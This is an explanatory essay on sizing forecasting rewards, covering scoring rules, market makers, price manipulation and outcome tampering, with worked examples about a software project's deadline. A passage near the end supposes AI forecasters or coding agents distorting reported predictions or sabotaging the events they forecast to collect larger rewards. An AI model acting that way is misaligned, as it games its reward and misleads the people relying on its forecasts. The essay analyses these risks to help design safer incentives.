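# How large to make forecasting rewards so that AI forecasters neither distort predictions nor tamper with outcomes

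## What a forecasting reward buys and the two ways it can fail

A forecasting reward is a payment that depends on how well a prediction matches what later happens. A scoring rule sets the payment with a formula based on the stated probability and the outcome. A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event occurs, so a price of 30 cents implies a 30% chance. With either method, someone has to decide how much money to offer, and that amount affects whether forecasters report what they believe and whether they tamper with the outcome.

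Microsoft ran markets of this kind on its own projects. *Prediction Markets at Microsoft* (Berg, 2007) listed a dozen markets on the schedules of six product groups. Employees bet a virtual currency that converted into tickets for a prize drawing. The schedule forecasts were extremely accurate, "sometimes uncannily so", but not everyone welcomed them. Some of the markets undermined management, and somebody shut one down before its scheduled close.

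Berg recorded an objection that people would predict success to look good. For example, if executives cancel projects that the market price suggests will be late, a project manager who knows his release will probably slip may be willing to lose a few bets on "on time" to protect it. This is price manipulation, which means trading or reporting to move the forecast away from what the evidence supports. Berg also noted a concern that one person could tip a project into a later date range. A tester who has bet on "late" could win by finding one more bug to investigate in the final week. This is outcome tampering, which means acting on the predicted event, or on the measurement that settles it, to profit from a forecast or bet. Berg reported no instance of either, and the reward of a few raffle tickets gave people little reason to harm a release.

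The stake is how much a forecaster's reward can vary with the forecast and the outcome. If the stake is small, the manager gives up little by making losing bets, but if it is large, the tester gains a lot from the delay.

A company market on a narrow question usually needs a subsidy as well, meaning money that a sponsor is willing to lose to traders in exchange for their information. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) points out that people who care only about their winnings have no reason to bet against each other, since one can gain only what another loses. If a single tester knows something about the schedule and her colleagues know that they know nothing, none of them will bet against her, and her knowledge stays private unless a sponsor puts up money for her to win.

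### Paying one forecaster for the truth

We start with the tester alone, before adding a market. She believes the project has a 20% chance of finishing on time, and the company wants to know that number. Suppose it pays her $100 times the probability she gave to the outcome that occurs. An honest report earns her $20 if the project is on time and $80 if it is late, which averages $68 by her own beliefs. A report of 0% averages $80, so she does best by claiming to be certain that the project will be late.

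A proper scoring rule removes that temptation, because a forecaster who cannot affect the outcome gets the highest expected reward by reporting their true beliefs. The two best-known examples are the quadratic rule, which Brier introduced in 1950, and the logarithmic rule, which Good introduced in 1952. A simple version of the quadratic rule pays $100 minus $100 times the squared gap between the reported probability and the outcome, counting "on time" as 1 and "late" as 0.

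| Reported chance of finishing on time | Payment if on time | Payment if late | Average payment, if the true chance is 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0 | $100 | $80 |
| 20% | $36 | $96 | $84 |
| 50% | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| 80% | $96 | $36 | $48 |

An honest report earns, on average, $4 more than false certainty and $36 more than a report of 80%. Multiplying every payment by 50 raises those margins to $200 and $1,800. Properness therefore determines the shape of the payment but not its size. The size matters when the forecaster has an outside incentive, meaning anything she gains or loses from the forecast or event apart from the forecasting reward. If a $500 bonus depends on executives seeing 80%, a $36 penalty will not keep her honest, but an $1,800 penalty will.

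Even with a proper scoring rule, the way a company awards prizes can also encourage dishonest predictions. Berg and Proebsting (2009), in *Hanson's Automated Market Maker*, warned from their experience at Microsoft that prizes for the top few traders reward risky predictions that the traders may not believe. Giving out raffle tickets in proportion to winnings avoids this, but traders were frustrated when someone with a small balance won. Berg and Proebsting compromised by offering a large raffle prize and a smaller prize for the top trader.

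A reward can encourage research as well as honesty. The computer scientist John McCarthy worked on both in a 1956 paper, "Measures of the value of information". In a letter to Martin Shubik of Yale, McCarthy (1981) recalled the set-up, in which a client pays a weatherman according to the probabilities he states and the weather that follows, and the weatherman can run experiments at his own expense. The problem was to find a payment rule that would lead the weatherman to run the experiments the client would choose if the client bore their cost. McCarthy's solution amounts to selling the weatherman the client's business, together with a fair side bet on the weather at the odds that held before any experiment. The weatherman then cares about the forecast as much as the client did. The stake that leads to the right amount of research can therefore be about as large as everything the client has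 riding on the weather.

A weather forecaster with that much at stake is safe to employ because he cannot change the weather. McCarthy's paper explicitly assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client "can influence the predicted event", as quoted by Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. They study performative predictions, which change the probability of what they predict, and observe that most work on scoring rules assumes the forecast has no effect on the outcome. A software schedule clearly violates McCarthy's condition, since the people who know most about it are writing the software. Berg found that good project managers were reluctant to accept a schedule "except as something under their control".

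Under the quadratic reward, once the tester has reported 20%, she receives $96 if the project is late and $36 if it is on time. The rule that made her report honestly now gives her $60 more if the project is late, or $3,000 more if the reward is fifty times larger. Her report was truthful when she made it, but nothing in the definition of a proper rule prevents her from then delaying the project to get the larger reward.

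### From a score to a market

Scoring rules work on one person at a time. A company that asks ten employees gets ten numbers, and Hanson's 2003 paper reviews discouraging results about how to merge them. For instance, a merging procedure that meets any two of three reasonable-looking requirements must copy a single person's opinion.

Hanson's alternative, the market scoring rule, keeps one public forecast that anyone may change at any time. After the event, the sponsor pays each person who changed it the score of their new forecast minus the score of the one it replaced, so anyone who made the forecast worse loses money. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) showed that ten people who move the forecast in small steps cost the sponsor exactly as much as one person who makes the whole move, because the intermediate scores cancel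 when the payments are added up.

The logarithmic version gives a forecast the score b ln(rᵢ) when outcome i occurs. Here rᵢ is the probability that the forecast assigned to outcome i, ln is the natural logarithm, and b is a positive sum of money that the sponsor chooses. A trader who moves the probability of outcome i from p₀ᵢ to rᵢ thus receives

b ln(rᵢ) − b ln(p₀ᵢ) = b ln(rᵢ / p₀ᵢ)

if that outcome occurs. The amount is a gain if the trader had raised the probability and a loss if the trader had lowered it.

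Traders can meet the same rule as a shop that sells shares. For each of n possible outcomes there is a share that pays $1 if the outcome occurs and nothing otherwise. A computer program, the automated market maker, always quotes a price at which it will buy or sell. Its only record is the net number of shares it has sold so far, q₁ for the first outcome, q₂ for the second and so on. From these numbers it computes a cost function:

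C(q) = b ln( exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

A trader whose purchase changes the totals from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of a very small purchase is the slope of this function, as Dudík, Frongillo and Wortman Vaughan (2014), in *Market Making with Decreasing Utility for Information*, set out for cost functions in general. For the logarithmic rule the slope is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / ( exp(q₁/b) + exp(q₂/b) + … + exp(qₙ/b) )

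These prices lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so they serve as probabilities. Buying a share raises its price and lowers the others. Doubling b, the liquidity parameter, doubles both the number of shares and the amount of money a trader needs to move the price by a given amount.

If all n outcomes open at the same price, the sponsor's loss stays below b ln n. When outcome i occurs, the program has taken in C(q) − C(0) from traders and must pay out qᵢ dollars, so it loses qᵢ − C(q) + C(0). This loss is less than C(0) because C(q) is always greater than qᵢ, since the sum inside the logarithm contains exp(qᵢ/b) plus other positive terms. With no shares sold, each of the n terms in that sum equals 1, so C(0) = b ln n. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Pari-Mutuel Information Market Design* (2009) reaches the same figure as a special case of a wider family of markets. The limit holds even against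 traders who know the outcome for certain. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) treats this property as crucial because it means such traders cannot bankrupt the market maker. If the opening prices differ, the sponsor could lose up to b ln 20 on an outcome that opens at 5 cents.

The company opens a market on its deadline with b = $100 and both outcomes at 50 cents, so it can lose at most $100 × ln 2 = $69.31. The tester believes the probability of "on time" is 20%, so she buys 138.63 shares of "late" to bring the price of "on time" down to 20 cents. The shares cost her $91.63, or about 66 cents each on average, because the price of "late" rises from 50 to 80 cents as she buys. If the project is late, she collects $138.63, for a profit of $47.00. If it is on time, she loses the $91.63. The scoring formula gives the same gain and loss, as 100 ln(0.8/0.5)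 and 100 ln(0.2/0.5).

Berg and Proebsting called choosing b "a vexing problem". Prices swing wildly on any trade if b is too low and barely move if it is too high. Their rule of thumb starts from the largest bet the market should need. If a $1,000 bet on one of two outcomes should raise its price from 50 to 99 cents, b is about $256 and the sponsor can lose at most about $177. This is a sensible way to get readable prices, but it doesn't account for what a manager might gain from a false price or a tester from a delay. At Microsoft, b was also an amount of virtual currency, and the real stake depended on what the raffle prizes were worth.

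A sponsor cannot avoid the link between liquidity and loss by choosing another formula. *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* (Chen, 2012) compares a broad class of market makers and finds that, under some regularity conditions, guaranteeing a minimum level of liquidity also sets a minimum for the worst-case loss. For a fixed loss limit, some designs offer more liquidity near even odds and others offer more near the extremes, but none offers more than the others at all odds.

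### What honesty earns and distortion costs

The tester's bet wins $47.00 with probability 0.8 and loses $91.63 with probability 0.2, for an average profit of $19.27. The general formula takes one line. If the true probabilities are p and a trader moves the forecast from p₀ to r, the average profit is the payment for each outcome weighted by that outcome's true probability:

b × Σᵢ pᵢ ln(rᵢ / p₀ᵢ)

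An honest trader who knows p sets r equal to p, and the sum becomes the Kullback-Leibler divergence of p₀ from p:

KL(p, p₀) = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p₀ᵢ)

The divergence is the average amount by which the logarithmic score of the true probabilities exceeds that of another forecast, when outcomes occur as often as the true probabilities imply. It is zero if the two forecasts agree and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order of the two forecasts. KL is 0.193 when the truth is 20% and the forecast is 50%, and 0.223 when the truth is 50% and the forecast is 20%.

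A trader who moves the price from p₀ to the true probability p expects to earn b × KL(p, p₀). A trader who starts at p and moves the price to a false r expects to earn b × Σᵢ pᵢ ln(rᵢ / pᵢ), which equals −b × KL(p, r), and so loses money on average. Moving the price from any other p₀ to r earns b × KL(p, p₀) − b × KL(p, r) on average, which is b × KL(p, r) less than the trader would earn by moving it to p. These results assume that the trader holds the shares until the event settles them, cares only about average profit, and cannot affect the outcome.

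Suppose the project manager arrives after the tester has brought the price to 20 cents, and that she was right. To show the executives 80%, he buys 277.26 shares of "on time" for $138.63. He will either win $138.63 or lose it, and he wins only one time in five, so he expects to lose $83.18. Other distortions cost him more or less:

| False price of "on time" (true chance 20%) | Expected loss at b = $100 | Expected loss at b = $10,000 |
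|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $0.70 | $70 |
| 50 cents | $19.27 | $1,927 |
| 80 cents | $83.18 | $8,318 |
| 99 cents | $318.57 | $31,857 |

Small distortions lose very little money. For a shift of size d near the truth, the loss is roughly b × d² / (2p(1 − p)), so halving the shift cuts the loss to about a quarter. Pretending to be certain loses far more, and the loss grows without limit as the false price approaches $1. A manager who needs a slightly optimistic number is therefore much harder to deter than one who needs a wildly optimistic one.

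In these examples, the sponsor can lose at most $69.31 at b = $100, or $6,931 at b = $10,000. The next informed trader expects to earn exactly what the manager expects to lose, by moving the price back to 20 cents. But if that trader can delay the project, the manager has made the delay more profitable. With "late" down to 20 cents, someone who can make the project late for certain and buys until the price reaches 99 cents gains $160 at b = $100, and about $16,000 at b = $10,000. Raising b therefore increases both the manager's expected loss from lying and the profit from sabotage.

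### How much effort to buy

Under this formula, the sponsor also in effect buys reductions in uncertainty, at b dollars per unit of entropy. Entropy is the standard measure of how uncertain a set of probabilities is. It is 0.69 for a fair coin, 0.50 for a 20% chance, and zero for a certainty. If the sponsor opens the market at her honest probabilities and traders end up certain of the outcome, she expects to pay b times the entropy of those opening probabilities. If traders reduce the uncertainty without eliminating it, and she accepts their final forecast, Hanson's 2007 paper gives her expected payment as proportional to the fall in entropy.

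The sponsor would then set b according to what the information is worth. Dudík and colleagues define the market maker's utility for a belief as the most a trader who holds it can expect to earn, and say this should ideally match the sponsor's real interest in the information. Hanson proposed something similar for companies in "Foul Play in Information Markets", his chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). Specialists would estimate the value of more accurate forecasts on each topic, and the company would subsidise each topic to match. It would pay in a separate internal currency, and employees who steadily accumulated it could claim credit in their performance reviews.

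Hanson avoided cash because employees who can bet large sums on company events may neglect their other work to play the market. But if they can bet only play money or small sums, they may not see why they should bother. Hanson asked how markets can induce "enough, but not too much, effort".

His question about working hours is just as hard to answer when the effort goes into moving the price or the event. In the same chapter, he judged manipulation a weak concern for markets, but sabotage a real one where events are small relative to the trading stakes. His suggested remedies for sabotage included limits on each trader's position. But a stake large enough to draw out what the tester knows, or to keep the manager honest, may also be large enough to make causing a delay profitable. The forecast's value to the company has no particular connection to how easily one employee can delay the schedule.

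The question now extends to AI systems. A company can pay an AI agent for its forecasts or let it trade, and a developer can train a model by rewarding predictions that score well. McCarthy's assumption is doubtful in these cases because the system that makes the forecast may also act on the event. For example, a coding agent that predicts when a release will be ready may also be writing the code for it. Budgets also do less to limit the reward, since a sponsor of human traders has to find the money for a larger b, whereas a developer can multiply a training score by a thousand without spending anything. In his letter, McCarthy suspected that society often works better than incentive theory would predict, because people want to do what others expect of them, apart from any direct reward. He doubted that a contractor would do a sloppy job just because it was his last before retirement. A company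 that runs a market among its own staff relies heavily on this motive, and developers would need to test whether a trained model has anything like it.

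## Models of price manipulation: why small subsidies invite it

Most economic models of price manipulation use McCarthy's assumption that nobody in the market can change the event, so a trader can interfere only with the forecast. In these models, the right size for the subsidy depends on how much the information is worth and how much protection the subsidy provides against someone who wants a false price.

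### What a sponsor would pay for information

Tetlock and Hahn (2007), in *Optimal Liquidity Provision for Decision Makers*, imagine a farmer who must decide how much effort to put into planting before she knows how much rain will fall. If she puts in effort x and its productivity turns out to be y, she earns 2xy − x². Everyone starts with the same belief about y, a normal distribution with mean zero and variance V₀. She does best by setting x equal to her estimate of y. Her expected profit is then V₀ minus the variance that remains after she has seen a forecast, so a perfect forecast is worth V₀ to her.

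Local weather experts can learn about the rain at a cost, so the farmer opens a market where they trade a security that pays y. They submit their orders simultaneously, before they know the price. She then sets the price at p = λQ, where Q is the net number of shares they ordered. Each share moves the price by λ, so 1/λ plays the same role as b in Hanson's market maker. A commercial market maker would refuse to run this market because he would lose money on average to traders who all know more than he does. The farmer accepts the loss because the price helps her make better planting decisions.

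Each expert chooses how much to learn, measured by v, the share of the variance in y that his research explains. It ranges from 0 for no information to 1 for a perfect forecast. Suppose there is only one expert, and he estimates y at m after his research. If he orders q shares, the price becomes λq and he expects to make q(m − λq), which is largest when q = m/(2λ). The price then moves halfway to his estimate. He stops there because each further share raises the price of all the shares he is buying. The farmer knows this, so she doubles the price to recover his estimate.

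His expected trading profit is vV₀/(4λ). The research costs him ½cv², where c is a constant, so he adds precision until the extra cost, cv, equals the extra profit, V₀/(4λ). His trading profit is then cv², twice his research cost, and the farmer pays that profit. Tetlock and Hahn prove that her loss is double the total research cost for any number of experts.

If V₀ and c are both $1,000, a perfect forecast is worth $1,000 to the farmer and costs the expert $500 to make. Their equations then give these figures:

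| Precision of the research (v) | Value to the farmer | Expert's research cost | Farmer's expected market loss | Farmer's net gain | Value minus research cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | $250 | $31 | $63 | $188 | $219 |
| 0.50 | $500 | $125 | $250 | $250 | $375 |
| 0.75 | $750 | $281 | $563 | $188 | $469 |
| 1.00 | $1,000 | $500 | $1,000 | $0 | $500 |

The farmer does best with v = 0.5, although she and the expert together would do best with a perfect forecast. A perfect forecast would cost her as much as it was worth. To get more research, she has to make the market more liquid, which pays the expert more for everything he knows, including what he would have found out anyway.

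With one expert, she always buys half of the socially optimal precision. Competition among experts brings her closer to the social optimum, but she still falls short of it. For N experts, her best choice of v solves v[(N − 1)v + 1]² = V₀/(2c), while the social optimum solves the same equation with V₀/c on the right-hand side. When N is very large, the left-hand side is close to N²v³, so halving the right-hand side divides v by the cube root of 2. In the limit, her subsidy yields 79.4% of the socially optimal information.

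Hanson reaches a similar view in a blog post, *Futarchy Liquidity Details*, about markets that advise on decisions. He argues that a sponsor is probably the only buyer of the information and should offer less than it is worth to her. He also suggests that she can pay less for the same information by letting liquidity, and with it the reward, rise from zero on a schedule that traders can predict. A trader who waits for a better reward risks losing the sale to someone else with the same information, so the cheapest supplier should sell when the reward reaches the second-cheapest supplier's cost. This doesn't work if a trader knows that nobody else has the information, because that trader can wait for the reward to peak.

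So far the sponsor has had no reason to worry about lying. Her ideal subsidy depends on the value of the forecast and the cost of research. It is a deliberate compromise that provides less liquidity than would be best for everyone.

### A trader who cares about the decision

Tetlock and Hahn then add a stakeholder, who could be a consumer, a rival producer or an employee. The stakeholder gains θx from the farmer's effort, where θ may be positive or negative and only he knows its value. Everyone else believes that θ is normally distributed with mean zero and variance Vθ. To keep the mathematics manageable, Tetlock and Hahn now assume a single expert, who knows y exactly and paid nothing to learn it.

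If the stakeholder moves the price by d, he expects to lose d²/λ on the trade. The move changes the farmer's effort by kd, where k is how strongly she responds to the price, and that change is worth θkd to him. His best choice is therefore d = λkθ/2. In a more liquid market, where λ is smaller, a given distortion costs him more, so he distorts the price less. The expert still moves the price halfway to the truth whatever λ is.

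A commercial market maker is now willing to run the market, because the stakeholder's losses cover the expert's winnings. He breaks even at λ = √(V₀/Vθ). At that setting, the price removes exactly half of the farmer's uncertainty, no matter how much the stakeholder cares about the decision. If traders expect the stakeholder to push the price harder, the market maker lets each share move the price less, and the expert trades more heavily.

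The farmer can do better than this by subsidising the market, but only if Vθ is smaller than V₀. Suppose V₀ is again $1,000 and Vθ is 12% of V₀. Without a subsidy, λ is 2.89 and the price is worth $500 to her. By Tetlock and Hahn's equations, her best choice is to cut λ to 1.11. She then expects to lose $150 in the market, but the price becomes worth $750 to her.

In Tetlock and Hahn's proof, the stakeholder trades more aggressively in a more liquid market, although they explain the improvement partly by saying that he trades less aggressively. His order is kθ/2 shares, and k rises from 1 to 1.5 in this example because the farmer knows that a subsidised price underreacts and so responds to it more strongly. The stakeholder buys 50% more shares, but each one moves the price so much less that his total distortion of the price falls by 42%.

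When Vθ is at least as large as V₀, the farmer offers no subsidy, even though these are the cases where someone has most reason to distort the price. The stakeholder's losses are already enough to attract the expert, and the farmer finds it too expensive to add to a busy market. But the price still removes only half of the farmer's uncertainty, so a sponsor who wanted an accurate forecast for its own sake would offer a subsidy.

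Tetlock and Hahn also show that the farmer can get the same results without running the market herself, by sending random orders to a commercial market maker and allowing for those orders when she reads the price. Her random orders lose money to the expert on average, and that loss is the subsidy. A manipulator whose wishes nobody can predict subsidizes the expert in much the same way, with his own money.

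### How a manipulator can improve the price

With a commercial market maker, the expert's expected profit in the stakeholder model is √(V₀Vθ)/4, and the stakeholder pays all of it. If the typical size of θ doubles, so does the expert's profit, but accuracy doesn't change in Tetlock and Hahn's version because the expert already knows everything. Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, study a similar market in which traders can choose to become better informed, so a larger profit pays for more research.

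In Hanson and Oprea's model, a manipulator wants the price to be close to some target, and his satisfaction falls with the square of the gap. The other traders don't know the target, but they know how targets vary from one manipulator to another. Hanson and Oprea find that the average target has no effect on prices. If everyone expects the project manager to push "on time" up by 20 points, they sell enough to cancel the expected push. Only the unpredictable part of his demand remains, and it carries no information about the schedule. Economists call this noise trading, and informed traders profit from it. Hanson and Oprea conclude that a wider spread of possible targets can raise average accuracy because it makes being informed more profitable.

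Hanson explains the result further in his post *Rah Price Manipulators*. Once everyone else has placed their orders, a manipulator who buys more raises the price, and he can mislead people if they underestimate how much he wants to. But averaged over everything he might have wanted and all the information anyone might hold, the possibility that he is trading makes the price more accurate. Hanson adds that this "isn't an absolute guarantee", because the theory makes some assumptions.

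Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, point out that Hanson and Oprea assume the mean and variance of the manipulator's target are common knowledge among traders. Given that assumption, they find it not very surprising that traders can cancel out the manipulator's effect on average. They add that the result does not apply to market scoring rules. Because the result is an average over many possible managers, it also offers little reassurance to a company that has run one market on one deadline.

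Hanson and Oprea's model also assumes that traders are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average profit. *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (2004), which announced an early version of the model, stated this assumption, and a blog post, *manipulating futures markets* (2004), called the argument unconvincing because of it. A cautious trader who thinks a price is wrong will bet less against it than the model requires. The objection matters less when bets are small compared with traders' wealth, as they are in many such markets, but raising b makes the bets larger.

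Finally, the other traders need enough money to respond. In *prediction market manipulation* (2010), a blogger discussed an odd price in a temperature market on iPredict, a New Zealand betting site. He doubted that a manipulator was responsible, because no policy depended on the price, and thought a wealthy trader was a more likely cause. But he warned that prices can stay wrong for a long time if a site does not allow large deposits.

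Suppose the project manager has again spent $138.63 to move "on time" from its true value of 20 cents to 80 cents, at b = $100. Moving the price back also takes $138.63, so if each rival can deposit only $50, three of them are needed. At b = $10,000, moving it back takes $13,863, or 278 rivals with $50 each. The danger is that the manager has more to spend than his rivals do, since a deposit limit that applied to him too would stop him in the same way. Raising b makes it more profitable to correct a false price, but traders also need more money to do it.

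### When nobody else can find the information

Traders can profit from a manipulator's mistakes only if they know more than the manipulator, and often the person with a reason to lie knows most. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2014), in *Market manipulation with outside incentives*, study this case with two traders in a logarithmic market. In their example, traders predict how widespread flu will be, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would use the market to decide how much vaccine to buy. Alice trades first, on behalf of a vaccine maker. Bob trades second, and the CDC acts on the price after his trade.

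Alice and Bob each have a private signal, either high or low. An honest Alice would report the probability f_H after a high signal and f_L after a low one. Her company also earns an outside payoff that rises with the final price. If Bob expects honesty, Alice can report f_H after a low signal, and he will combine this false report with his own signal and leave the price too high. Chen and colleagues set b to 1 in their calculations. With b written out, an equilibrium in which Alice always tells the truth exists only if

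b × KL(f_L, f_H) ≥ G

Here G is the extra outside payoff Alice can expect if her signal is low but Bob believes it is high. The left-hand side is her expected market loss from lying about her signal, calculated using the divergence from the previous section. To deter the lie, this loss must be at least as large as G.

In one of their examples, f_L is 54% and f_H is 64%, and fooling Bob raises the final price by 10 points whatever his own signal is. Suppose this is worth $1 million to the vaccine maker. KL(0.54, 0.64) is 0.021, so at b = $10 million the lie costs Alice $210,000 and she tells it. To remove the temptation, b has to be about $47.6 million. A market of that size that opened at even odds could lose up to $33 million, which is 33 times what the lie is worth. The sponsor has to risk this much because the market penalizes such a small lie only lightly.

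A smaller market can still end at the right price if Alice spends money to convince Bob that her signal is high. At b = $10 million, she can do this by reporting 75% instead of 64%. If her signal were low, the same report would cost her about $1 million in the market, which is all she could hope to gain by it, so Bob can infer that her signal is high. When it is high, the exaggeration costs her about $298,000, and Bob then corrects the price. Chen and colleagues compare this with Michael Spence's model of the job market, in which able workers get degrees that don't make them more productive, because less able workers would find the same degrees not worth getting.

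This kind of equilibrium exists if the highest report Alice would be willing to make after a high signal is at least as high as the highest she would make after a low one. Chen and colleagues show that this condition always holds when the two traders' signals are independent. It can fail when the signals are correlated, because Alice may then have much more to gain from deceiving Bob after a low signal. Even when the condition holds, there can be other equilibria in which Alice sometimes makes the same report after either signal, so the CDC loses information. Chen and colleagues give reasons to consider the informative equilibria more natural, but the traders could still play one of the others.

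The problem is worse when Bob knows only the probability that Alice has an outside payoff, not whether she has one. If she has no outside payoff and a high signal, she reports 64%. If she has the payoff and a low signal, she can also report 64%, and Bob cannot tell which is true. Chen and colleagues prove that, under this uncertainty, some information is always lost if b is too small to deter the lie. Once b is large enough, Bob's uncertainty no longer matters, because Alice does not want to lie whether or not she has the payoff.

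In Hanson and Oprea's model, uncertainty about the manipulator improved the price, but their other traders can do their own research, whereas Bob cannot check what Alice knows. A commenter on *Rah Price Manipulators* asked how an insider with data that nobody else can obtain could prove that he is not a manipulator. The reply was that the price may not reach the insider's value in a particular case, but that the market does better on average. That average is little help to the CDC if Alice has the best information about this year's flu, or to a company that relies on a single tester.

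### A manipulator who ignores losses

Huang and Shoham consider a manipulator whom no market loss can deter. Their example is a market on whether a scientific paper will collect a certain number of citations. If the paper's author is an assistant professor facing a tenure decision, she might pay more than a dollar for a share that pays out at most a dollar. The manipulator in their model has no information of her own and wants the final price to be as high as possible, however much she loses, so b has no effect on her.

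The damage then depends on whether the honest trader who trades after her suspects manipulation. If he knows she is a manipulator, he ignores her trade and sets the price according to his own evidence. If he suspects nothing, she pretends to have the most favourable signal and he believes her. If he is unsure, she chooses at random which of several highly favourable signals to claim, because always claiming the best one would give her away.

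Huang and Shoham propose a remedy for the most harmful case, in which nobody suspects the manipulator. They limit how far a trader can move the price in one turn and give the traders repeated turns. With a limit of 10 points, for example, a trader who moves the price from 50% to 43% has moved it less than the limit, so the others can infer her exact signal. A manipulator pretending to have an extreme signal usually has to keep pushing the price for longer. The market therefore stops as soon as all but one of the traders have revealed their signals, and the sponsor uses the price at that moment.

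The simulated markets had two to four traders, 100 possible signals and limits from 1 to 50 points. At every limit, the early price was closer to the truth on average than the final price. In the best cases, its error was 10% of the final price's error. With small enough limits, the manipulator was in most cases the last to reveal her signal more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for two traders and no limit. The method helped least when the honest traders' signals were also very favourable, because those traders then looked much like the manipulator.

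A smaller limit causes more delay, since the number of rounds grows exponentially as the limit shrinks, although the best limits often needed fewer than ten. A limit that is too small can also lose information, because honest traders may push the price back and forth without revealing anything more, and the stopping rule discards whatever the slowest trader has yet to express. In simulations without a manipulator the loss of accuracy was negligible, but Huang and Shoham attribute this mostly to the normal distributions they used, in which extreme signals are rare. An honest tester who has found a disastrous bug would have an extreme signal, and the rule would cut that tester off before the price fully reflected it.

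The simulated manipulator also ignores the stopping rule. If she knew the rule, she might claim a more moderate signal and use less than the full limit early on, so that the market would stop on someone else. The honest traders are similarly simple, since each maximises the profit from the current turn. The simulations therefore show that the rule works against a manipulator who does not adapt to it.

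If the manipulator trades last, honest traders can't correct the price, whatever they believe. In *Futarchy Liquidity Details*, Hanson suggests ending the period in which decision makers read the price at a random moment, so that nobody can plan to trade last. He would also provide much less liquidity during that period than before or after it. Informed traders would then trade at other times, and anyone still pushing the price would be easier to identify. But low liquidity also makes the price cheap to move while decision makers are reading it. The plan therefore depends on someone noticing the false price and trading against it, and Hanson would let the decision makers or their informed associates do so.

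### What a larger b can deter

Against someone who does count his losses, the effect of b depends on how the outside incentive is shaped. Suppose the project manager trades last and gains $10 for every percentage point he adds to the price of "on time". The true chance is still 20%. If he leaves the price at r, his expected payoff, apart from a constant, is

1,000r + b × (0.2 ln r + 0.8 ln(1 − r))

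Setting the slope of this expression to zero gives r − 0.2 = (1,000/b) × r(1 − r). The sponsor's largest possible loss is given below, assuming that the market opened at even odds.

| b | Most the sponsor can lose | Price the manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $69 | 92 cents |
| $1,000 | $693 | 45 cents |
| $10,000 | $6,931 | 21.7 cents |
| $100,000 | $69,315 | 20.2 cents |

With a small subsidy, a manipulator can report almost anything he likes. A larger subsidy shrinks the lie but never removes it, because his expected loss from a small distortion falls with the square of its size, while his gain falls only in proportion to it. In Chen and colleagues' model, Alice is completely honest when b, which sets the size of the subsidy, is above a certain level, because she has only two possible signals and so cannot tell a small lie. For most purposes a forecast that is 0.2 points too high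 does no harm, and raising b works best for those purposes.

If the manager instead gets a $500 bonus when the price reaches a threshold, a large enough b deters him completely. If executives set the threshold at 80%, b has to be about $601, and the sponsor can lose up to $417. If they set it at 25%, b has to be about $71,400, and the sponsor can lose up to $49,500. Protecting a forecast from a $500 bonus isn't worth risking that much, and changing the bonus would be far cheaper.

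The larger market also gives honest traders much larger positions. At b = $71,400, a tester who moves the price of "on time" from 50 to 20 cents holds about 99,000 shares that each pay $1 if the project is late.

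## Models of outcome tampering: when changing the event pays

Anyone who holds shares in an outcome gains when that outcome becomes more likely. If a tester holds x more shares of "late" than of "on time", and she can raise the chance of a late finish by Δ, doing so is worth xΔ to her on average. She comes out ahead if xΔ outweighs the extra work, the harm to her reputation and the risk of losing her job that result from the delay.

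The tester in the earlier examples held 138.63 shares of "late" at b = $100 and about 99,000 at b = $71,400. Suppose that investigating one more bug would raise the chance of a late finish from 80% to 90%. That would add $13.86 to her expected payout in the small market and about $9,900 in the large one, for the same afternoon of work. Her risk of being caught may rise with the stake, since a company is more likely to look into a delay if somebody won a lot of money on it. By similar reasoning, *Market Sabotage is Rare*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, predicts that if events are equally hard to influence, prediction markets will see far less sabotage than stock markets, because much less money is at stake.

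So far the tester's position is fixed before she considers tampering. In practice she would decide on her position and any tampering at the same time, and her colleagues might be betting against her.

### Traders who push in opposite directions

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, gave what they believed was the first formal analysis of this problem. In their model, employees bet with each other on whether a project will meet its deadline. The market has no sponsor or automated market maker, so it has no b. Employees trade because they start with different opinions about the project, and the size of their bets depends on how much they disagree and how much risk they will accept.

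Each employee can also pay to change the project's chance of success. A push of size mᵢ by employee i adds mᵢ to the log-odds of success, the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A negative mᵢ harms the project. The cost of a push, c(mᵢ), is the same in either direction, and each further bit of pushing costs more than the last.

An employee stops pushing when a little more would cost as much as it is worth to her. With the preferences that Ottaviani and Sørensen use, this condition simplifies to

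c′(mᵢ) = (πᵢ − p) / Aᵢ

Here c′(mᵢ) is the cost of pushing slightly further, πᵢ is the employee's probability that the project will succeed, p is the market price of a share in success, and Aᵢ measures how much she dislikes risk. An employee pushes for success if she thinks it is more likely than the price implies, and for failure if she thinks it is less likely.

The size of her position enters through the right-hand side. She buys more shares if she disagrees more with the price or minds risk less, and both of these also make her push harder. For small positions the condition is approximately

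c′(mᵢ) ≈ p(1 − p) × xᵢ

where xᵢ is her net number of shares in success and p(1 − p) is the rate at which a push changes the probability. With twice as many shares, she keeps pushing until the next bit of effort costs twice as much.

Suppose two employees are equally cautious, with A = 0.01 per dollar. After trading, one believes the project has a 50% chance of finishing on time and the other believes it has a 20% chance. The price is then 33.3 cents, the optimist holds about 69 "on time" shares, and the pessimist holds the same number of "late" shares. If a push of size m costs $25 × m², the optimist pushes up by 0.33 and the pessimist pushes down by 0.27. Together they spend $4.56, and the project's chances rise by only about 1.5 percentage points. If both were willing to take twice as much risk and still ended with beliefs of 50% and 20%, they would hold twice as many shares, push twice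 as hard and spend four times as much.

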